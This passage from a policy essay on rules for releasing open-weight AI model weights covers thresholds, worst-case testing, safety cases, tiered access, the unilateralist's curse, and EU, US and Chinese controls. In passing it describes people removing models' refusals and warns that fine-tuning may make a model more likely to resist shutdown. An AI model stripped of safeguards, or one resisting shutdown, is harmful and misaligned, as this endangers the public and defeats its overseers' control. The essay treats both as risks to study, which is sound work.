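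### When an equal model is already public

The best reply to absolute thresholds is that withholding a model achieves little once people can download an equal one. This is often right, but "equal" has to mean several things:

- The public model is as good in the same risk area after someone has strengthened both models in the same way.
- About as many people can afford to run it and know how to use it.
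- Its weights are already public. A competitor's announcement or a hosted service doesn't count.
- The new model is not a much better starting point for further training.

gpt-oss might have failed the second condition, because it needed far less hardware than its rivals. GLM-5.3 clearly failed the first when Z.ai released it, since no open model came close to it in hacking.

These conditions suggest a way to combine the two kinds of threshold. Below the absolute limit, a developer could publish a model that goes somewhat further than others. Above it, a developer could publish only a model that adds practically nothing to what people can already download. In the first example, the developers of the first three models could publish. The fourth would have to wait unless somebody else published a model that scored 52.

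Waiting could still be useful even if an equal model is certain to appear in three months, because defenders would have that time to prepare. But the fourth developer might reasonably resent having to wait, because it would lose customers to whichever competitor was least careful.

### The case for a shared standard

That unfairness is a reason to want the same rule for everyone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that each developer now decides alone. They say OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models seems sensible but is tied to "a moving target" and was made under the company's own framework without external oversight. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders had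 to trust them.

*Beyond the Binary* gives another example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests. R1 may have been much less useful than Opus 4 to someone making a weapon, but nobody could tell, because the companies had not run the same tests and published the results. That is a good argument for a common standard, even if R1 was harmless.

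They propose tiers in which access depends on how well a developer has demonstrated safety:

1. Most models could remain open to everyone.
2. A model that passes a danger threshold but is valuable to science could go to verified researchers, who would download it under security requirements.
3. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights.
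4. If no form of release is safe, the developer would not release the model.

Özcan and colleagues would base these decisions on risk rather than "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in each danger. Formal international standards would be ideal, but the bodies that write them work too slowly for AI, so the institutes would have to start with something less formal.

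The specialists matter because experts can study the same field and have different worries. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, while RAND, a research organisation, focused on language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but RAND was much more alarmed about how soon that might change. A single threshold for "biology" would hide this difference. A developer needs to know which abilities count, such as planning an experiment, finding a mistake in one or designing a new virus.

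The proposal has no thresholds, so a developer could not yet use it to decide whether to release a particular model's weights. It is more like a plan for writing a rule, and whoever completes it would have to say what to measure and how to treat uncertainty.

### Testing what an attacker would have

A developer should first remove the model's refusals, because almost anyone can now get an open model without them. Özcan and colleagues report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced open models. A person with no training in AI can download one as easily as the original.

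For the worst-case test that follows, the rule has to state how much money, skill, data and time it assumes the attacker has, because a model that is safe against an amateur may be unsafe against a criminal group with a million dollars. The rule should also assume the attacker has many attempts, good software tools and internet access.

Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. This matters most for loss of control. A company might adapt a model to manage its accounts without realising that the model has become more likely to resist shutdown. Developers should therefore repeat some safety tests after harmless fine-tuning.

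Then comes an allowance for improvements after release. A developer could use the following sum:

upper estimate = score after fine-tuning + allowance for later improvement + margin for error

Suppose a model scores 42 on the invented danger test after the developer has spent a million dollars fine-tuning it. The developer adds 5 points for better tools and methods over the next two years and 2 points because the test is imprecise, which gives an upper estimate of 49, just below the limit of 50. If the developer had tested only the public version, with its refusals in place, it might have measured 20 and concluded that the model was well below the limit.

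Nobody can know in advance how much improvement to allow for, but developers could estimate it by applying today's tools and training methods to open models from two years ago and measuring how much the scores rise. Some of the increases would probably be large. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and further training raised the score on ExploitBench by 30 points. If every developer had to allow for that much improvement, very few strong models would pass.

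It would be fairer to divide the responsibility. The original developer would account for what an attacker could do in private with the assumed budget. Anyone who published a substantially stronger version would have to test that version under the same rule. This works only if the second developer follows the rule, which is another reason for a shared standard.

Allowing a margin for error also requires larger trials. Suppose a developer gives a model to 20 novices, and none can complete a dangerous laboratory task. If the true success rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need to see about 300 novices all fail. Few developers could run a trial that large for every model, and a model might be out of date by the time its trial finished.

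So a rule cannot demand near-certainty from one experiment. Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case, a method developed by AISI in which a developer makes a precise claim and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. The claim might be that five biology graduates with $100,000 could not use the model to make a particular class of virus. The evidence could include a laboratory trial, written tests and results from similar models. A critic could challenge a weak point, such as an easy test or an unrealistically poor attacker, without arguing about whether the model is "safe" in general.

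Outside testers need the weights for some of this work. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through an API and so could not retrain it as an attacker would. Testers also need to know the thresholds before they begin, because otherwise the developer can set them after seeing the results.

### Defences outside the model

The limit need not stay at 50. If society gets better at preventing attacks, it can tolerate more capable open models. Thinking Machines makes this point about models that a developer has held back, which may become safe enough to publish later. Unlike DeepSeek's falling levels, a higher limit would then reflect a real decrease in danger.

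To reduce the risk of hacking, a rule could, for example, require the developer to search the hundred most widely used programs for serious flaws with its own model before publishing the weights. The developer would then wait until maintainers had fixed 90% of the flaws it found and most users had installed the fixes.

DNA screening works differently, because an attacker needs only one supplier to make a mistake. Suppose ten suppliers each catch 90% of disguised orders for dangerous DNA. If their mistakes are independent and they don't warn each other, an attacker who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one order through. If the first supplier to catch an order immediately alerts the rest, that chance falls to about 10%. A release rule should therefore require tests with disguised orders and a system for sharing warnings, as well as counting how many suppliers screen. Even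 then, a single supplier that doesn't screen could give an attacker a way around the others.

Özcan and colleagues recommend other preparations, including closer oversight of laboratory equipment and materials, teams that track and respond to misuse of AI, and regular exercises that simulate attacks. They say these should reinforce AI governance, not replace it. This limit is especially important in biology, where good screening may stop many amateurs but do little against someone who already has the materials.

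Supporters of open release could object that developers don't control other organisations' defences. A company might build a useful model, meet every testing requirement, and then wait years to release it because a hospital won't update its computers. This is a good reason to choose conditions that people can realistically meet and to set dates for reviewing them. But the rule should still take defences into account, because the hospital's patients will suffer if attackers use the model, whoever was responsible for the update.

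Thinking Machines argues that the stages of a release must move quickly enough that what defenders learn stays relevant. If competitors publish stronger models while defenders spend a year preparing for this one, some of that work may no longer help. A rule therefore needs both a minimum time for defenders to prepare and a date by which the developer must decide or explain the delay.

### Comparing weights with other forms of access

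Even a model that passes every test may be better offered as a hosted service. The developer should compare publishing the weights with the next most open option and ask who would benefit from the difference.

General estimates of the value of openness don't show how much releasing a particular model's weights would add beyond offering a hosted version of the same model. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy. They cite one study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers many kinds of software over many years.

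Özcan and colleagues compare their tier for verified researchers with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to genetic and medical data. But this tier needs particular care because one leaked copy of a model's weights would defeat the whole restriction, as happened with the first Llama. If 500 research groups each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39%. Their sandbox avoids this risk.

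Hosted fine-tuning also carries some risk. Thinking Machines, which sells it, says it allows more serious misuse than an API that only answers requests, although the provider can still step in.

Keeping the weights closed protects people only if nobody steals the weights. 程 reports that DeepSeek's policy includes measures against theft and unauthorised release. Any conditional rule should include such measures, because a theft could give attackers a dangerous model that most defenders don't have. A developer that can't protect such a model should not treat secrecy as a safe alternative to publication, or as one without drawbacks.

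The developer should publish its reasons for refusing to release weights, just as it does when it releases them. A short notice could name the risk area, give the test results as a range, identify the condition the model failed and say what would change the decision. It could leave out anything that would help an attacker. DeepSeek has promised such explanations only for models it releases.

Such notices would show whether the rule ever stops a release. Suppose a developer tests 20 models over several years and publishes all 20. The models may all have been safe, or the tests may have been too easy. If the developer withholds two and explains why, outsiders could later ask whether those two were more dangerous than the others, and whether the developer should have been stricter or more lenient.

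Some notices could reasonably be delayed. Announcing that a model is exceptionally good at designing viruses might encourage people to steal it or competitors to match it. The developer could tell a safety institute immediately and the public a few months later. The delay would need an end date, because otherwise the public might never be told.

### Whether this amounts to a ban

Critics may say that a rule with this many conditions amounts to a ban. A reviewer can always ask for one more test or a wider margin, and nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm. An organisation that opposes open weights could easily stop every release by demanding more evidence, without admitting that it was doing so.

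That danger is why the thresholds and deadlines have to be public before testing starts. But a well-written rule would not restrict most open models. Özcan and colleagues say that existing models need not be withdrawn and that open access may remain appropriate for most systems. A model such as Muse Glimmer, which runs on one graphics card, might need only a quick check that it isn't unusually good at something dangerous. Developers would run the expensive tests only on the few models that approach a threshold.

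For those few, the critics have a stronger point. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually become too capable for any safe form of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They accept that this follows naturally from taking the risks seriously. In such a case the rule really would ban publication, perhaps for a long time, and its supporters should say so. They would then have to answer the argument about concentrated power.

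Özcan and colleagues also think restraint could protect openness, since a single serious misuse might turn the public against all open models. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it gives people who value open weights a practical reason to care about the most dangerous release, even if they think the average one is harmless.

The other common objection is that only large companies can afford to comply. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, that is 0.4% of what a large company spends on a $500 million training run, but 20 times what a startup spends if it adapts somebody else's model for $100,000. Small developers might give up, while the largest closed companies keep their customers.

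The cost can be much lower for small developers if they don't have to repeat work. A startup that makes a minor change to a published model could rely on the original tests and check only what it changed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety institutes could run the expensive tests for everyone, funded by public money or a fee based on the developer's size. An old model that a startup adapts for customer service would rarely come near a danger threshold anyway.

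It also matters whether the rule's threshold is relative or absolute. If the requirements depend on the leading closed models, the companies that build those models affect what their open competitors may publish. Under DeepSeek's levels, a closed company can move a competitor from L3 to L2 by launching a stronger model, or leave it at L3 by keeping its best model secret. A small developer could do nothing about either decision. With an absolute limit, it would at least know what it had to achieve before spending money on training.

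## Who could hold developers to release conditions

A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed can't stop a competitor from publishing one just as dangerous, and one publication is enough to undo everyone else's restraint. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such mistakes are likely even if everyone involved means well.

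### One mistake is enough

In their model, each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want to act only if it would do more good than harm, but each estimates the effect with some random error. If the action is harmful, what happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, not on the average one. Where *N* developers each have a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release safe, the chance that at least one publishes is:

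P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten developers and a 10% chance of error each, this comes to 65%. Each developer gets the decision right nine times in ten, yet the model usually ends up public. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Ten developers could each publish the same harmful model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of error, independent of the others | 65% |
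| Half the time they all share one judgement, otherwise they judge independently | 38% |
| They always share one judgement | 10% |
| Each has a 1% chance of error, independent of the others | 10% |
| The same, plus a 20% chance that an eleventh developer would publish knowingly | 28% |

Real developers' judgements are probably neither fully independent nor identical. Many developers run the same public tests and compare their models with the same competitors, but they set their own thresholds. Shared judgement makes a harmful release less likely, but when it is wrong, all ten developers make the same mistake and none can warn the others.

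The last row covers a case outside the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, which assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Better tests cut the risk posed by careful developers from 65% to 10%, but they don't stop a company that publishes to win customers even though it expects harm.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning developers share evidence, or become more cautious the more others there are who could act. If a developer's tests look reassuring but several competitors have held back similar models, the developer should suspect that its tests are wrong. It can only do this if it knows about the competitors' decisions, which is another reason to publish decisions not to release. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in all collective action, since people who understand the problem can correct for it.

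*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often cite the curse to stop someone else from acting, and defends acting without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any one member can block something good. If ten reviewers each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block it 65% of the time, so giving more people a veto is a poor solution. If publication instead needed a majority vote, reviewers with the same error rate would approve a harmful model about once in 7,000 cases. Real reviewers share evidence and blind spots, so they would do worse, but one joint decision is still much safer than letting each of the ten decide alone whether to publish.

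### Who can see and stop a release

| Who applies the condition | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own committee | Can see all the test results and stop the release | Can follow reports of misuse and change later models |
| An outside evaluator | Can see what the developer shares, but can stop the release only if a contract or law allows it | Can test the weights freely and warn people |
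| A hosting platform | Can refuse to host the file | Can see downloads and modified versions on its own site, and delete them there |
| A government | Can see what the law makes developers disclose, and forbid publication if it has the legal power | Can investigate misuse, punish companies and order platforms in its territory to delete copies |

A developer's internal committee is in the best position to stop a dangerous release, but its members usually work for the company that wants to publish, as those on DeepSeek's committee do. Outside evaluators are more independent but have less power. METR, for example, could only make recommendations about gpt-oss. A developer could sign a contract not to publish until an evaluator approves, though it could then hire a more lenient evaluator for its next model.

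Hosting platforms can apply one condition to many developers at once. A platform could require a worst-case test before it hosts any model above a certain capability, or release the file only to people whose identity it has checked. It could also look for copies that have had their refusals removed. But a platform sees only the files and what the developer chooses to say about them, so it would need its own testers, or a safety institute's results, to know whether a model was dangerous.

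A platform can also remove a model too late to stop it spreading. Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. At that rate, people and programs would have downloaded it about 96,000 times before the site could delete it at the end of the first week. Even if only one download in a hundred went to somebody who kept the file, nearly 1,000 people would have had a copy to pass on. If a platform turns a developer away, the developer can also use another site or BitTorrent, so platforms can't enforce a release condition alone.

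Only a government can bind a developer that would publish knowingly, and only if it has some power over that developer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States perfectly controlled five of the ten developers in the first example, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one of the other five would publish the harmful model. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Businesses might adopt such models, but an attacker would still choose whichever model helped most.

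### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open-source models from some duties but not the most important ones. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from this if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

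This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so a model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time, as Muse Spark Open does, would exceed this threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

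Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The same duties apply whether the weights are open or closed. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before anyone can download it.

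This is closer to a conditional release rule than anything in American or Chinese law. But the Act sets no level of danger at which weights must stay closed, and developers don't need approval to publish. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under the Act's timetable it could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. A recall makes sense for a hosted service, but for published weights it would only stop the developer from handing out more copies. The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but a fine is little threat to a company with no office or paying customers there.

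### American export controls and the voluntary framework

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the control exempted any "published" model, meaning one the public could get and pass on without restrictions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open one. Each strong open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, the same drift that relative thresholds cause.

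The department does not currently enforce this control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. American officials have praised open models since 2025, and the White House's voluntary pre-release testing framework currently excludes open-weight models. None of these measures requires a developer to pass a test before publishing weights.

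The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026).

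Officials might try a similar order to stop a developer from publishing weights, but it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system either way.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how one such dispute ended. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and decided to print it, believing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. The US government persuaded a court to block the article in 1979 but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

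### China's draft controls

China's draft is newer and covers more. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, with public comment open until 15 November. But the draft also favours publication, because it leaves out technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

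According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 are both over the size limit, but only Kimi K3 is exempt, because its weights are already public.

New open-source releases would still need licences. In answers published with the draft, the ministry's spokesperson said these would be granted automatically, so a developer could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. The government would learn about a release but would not normally delay it. Using a restricted model through an API or app would need no licence, but installing one on computers abroad would. The outcome is mild, given that Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported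 during the summer that officials had discussed keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

The size limit is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking in September, but it has only 753 billion parameters. Other entries in the draft would address danger directly, by restricting AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and prohibiting exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code. If officials applied the prohibition to the weights of general-purpose models, it could work as a real release condition for hacking ability. They would first have to decide how good at writing attacks a model must be for the prohibition to cover it, and test models before publication.

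Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and each company decides for itself whether its technology is covered. Companies must enter the recipient and destination country on the form, which suits a sale to one customer much better than a public download. Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro while this system was in force. Even if the release counted as an export, the published rules required Moonshot only to register it, not to wait for permission.

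Under the American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft, a developer may need an ordinary licence to send unpublished weights to a few vetted researchers abroad, but it needs no licence, or gets one automatically, if it publishes them to the whole world. This is the wrong incentive for a government worried about misuse, because it discourages the careful, staged access that Thinking Machines and Özcan and colleagues recommend and favours publication, which nobody can undo.

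### Where export controls can still act

An export control works best when a known sender ships something to a known recipient, so that officials can check both and refuse a licence. Public weights can pass from anyone to anyone. Even before AI, controls on software and data fared far worse than controls on physical goods, as Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Several remain:

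- Before publication, a government can control transfers of the weights and require developers to protect them from theft.
- It can restrict the chips needed to train the next model, and so delay a developer that ignores release conditions.
- It can restrict the chips needed to run a published model, or require cloud companies to check who rents them.
- It can control hosted services and expert help with retraining, which an attacker may need to get the most from a model.

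Hardware is the most promising of these for very large models. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro have to rent equipment, so a cloud company can notice and cut off a customer who runs hundreds of copies against other people's networks. But a well-funded group can buy its own machines, and restrictions on chips also hurt the hospitals and small firms that open weights are supposed to help. Such restrictions don't limit the use of a model such as Muse Glimmer, which runs on a home computer.
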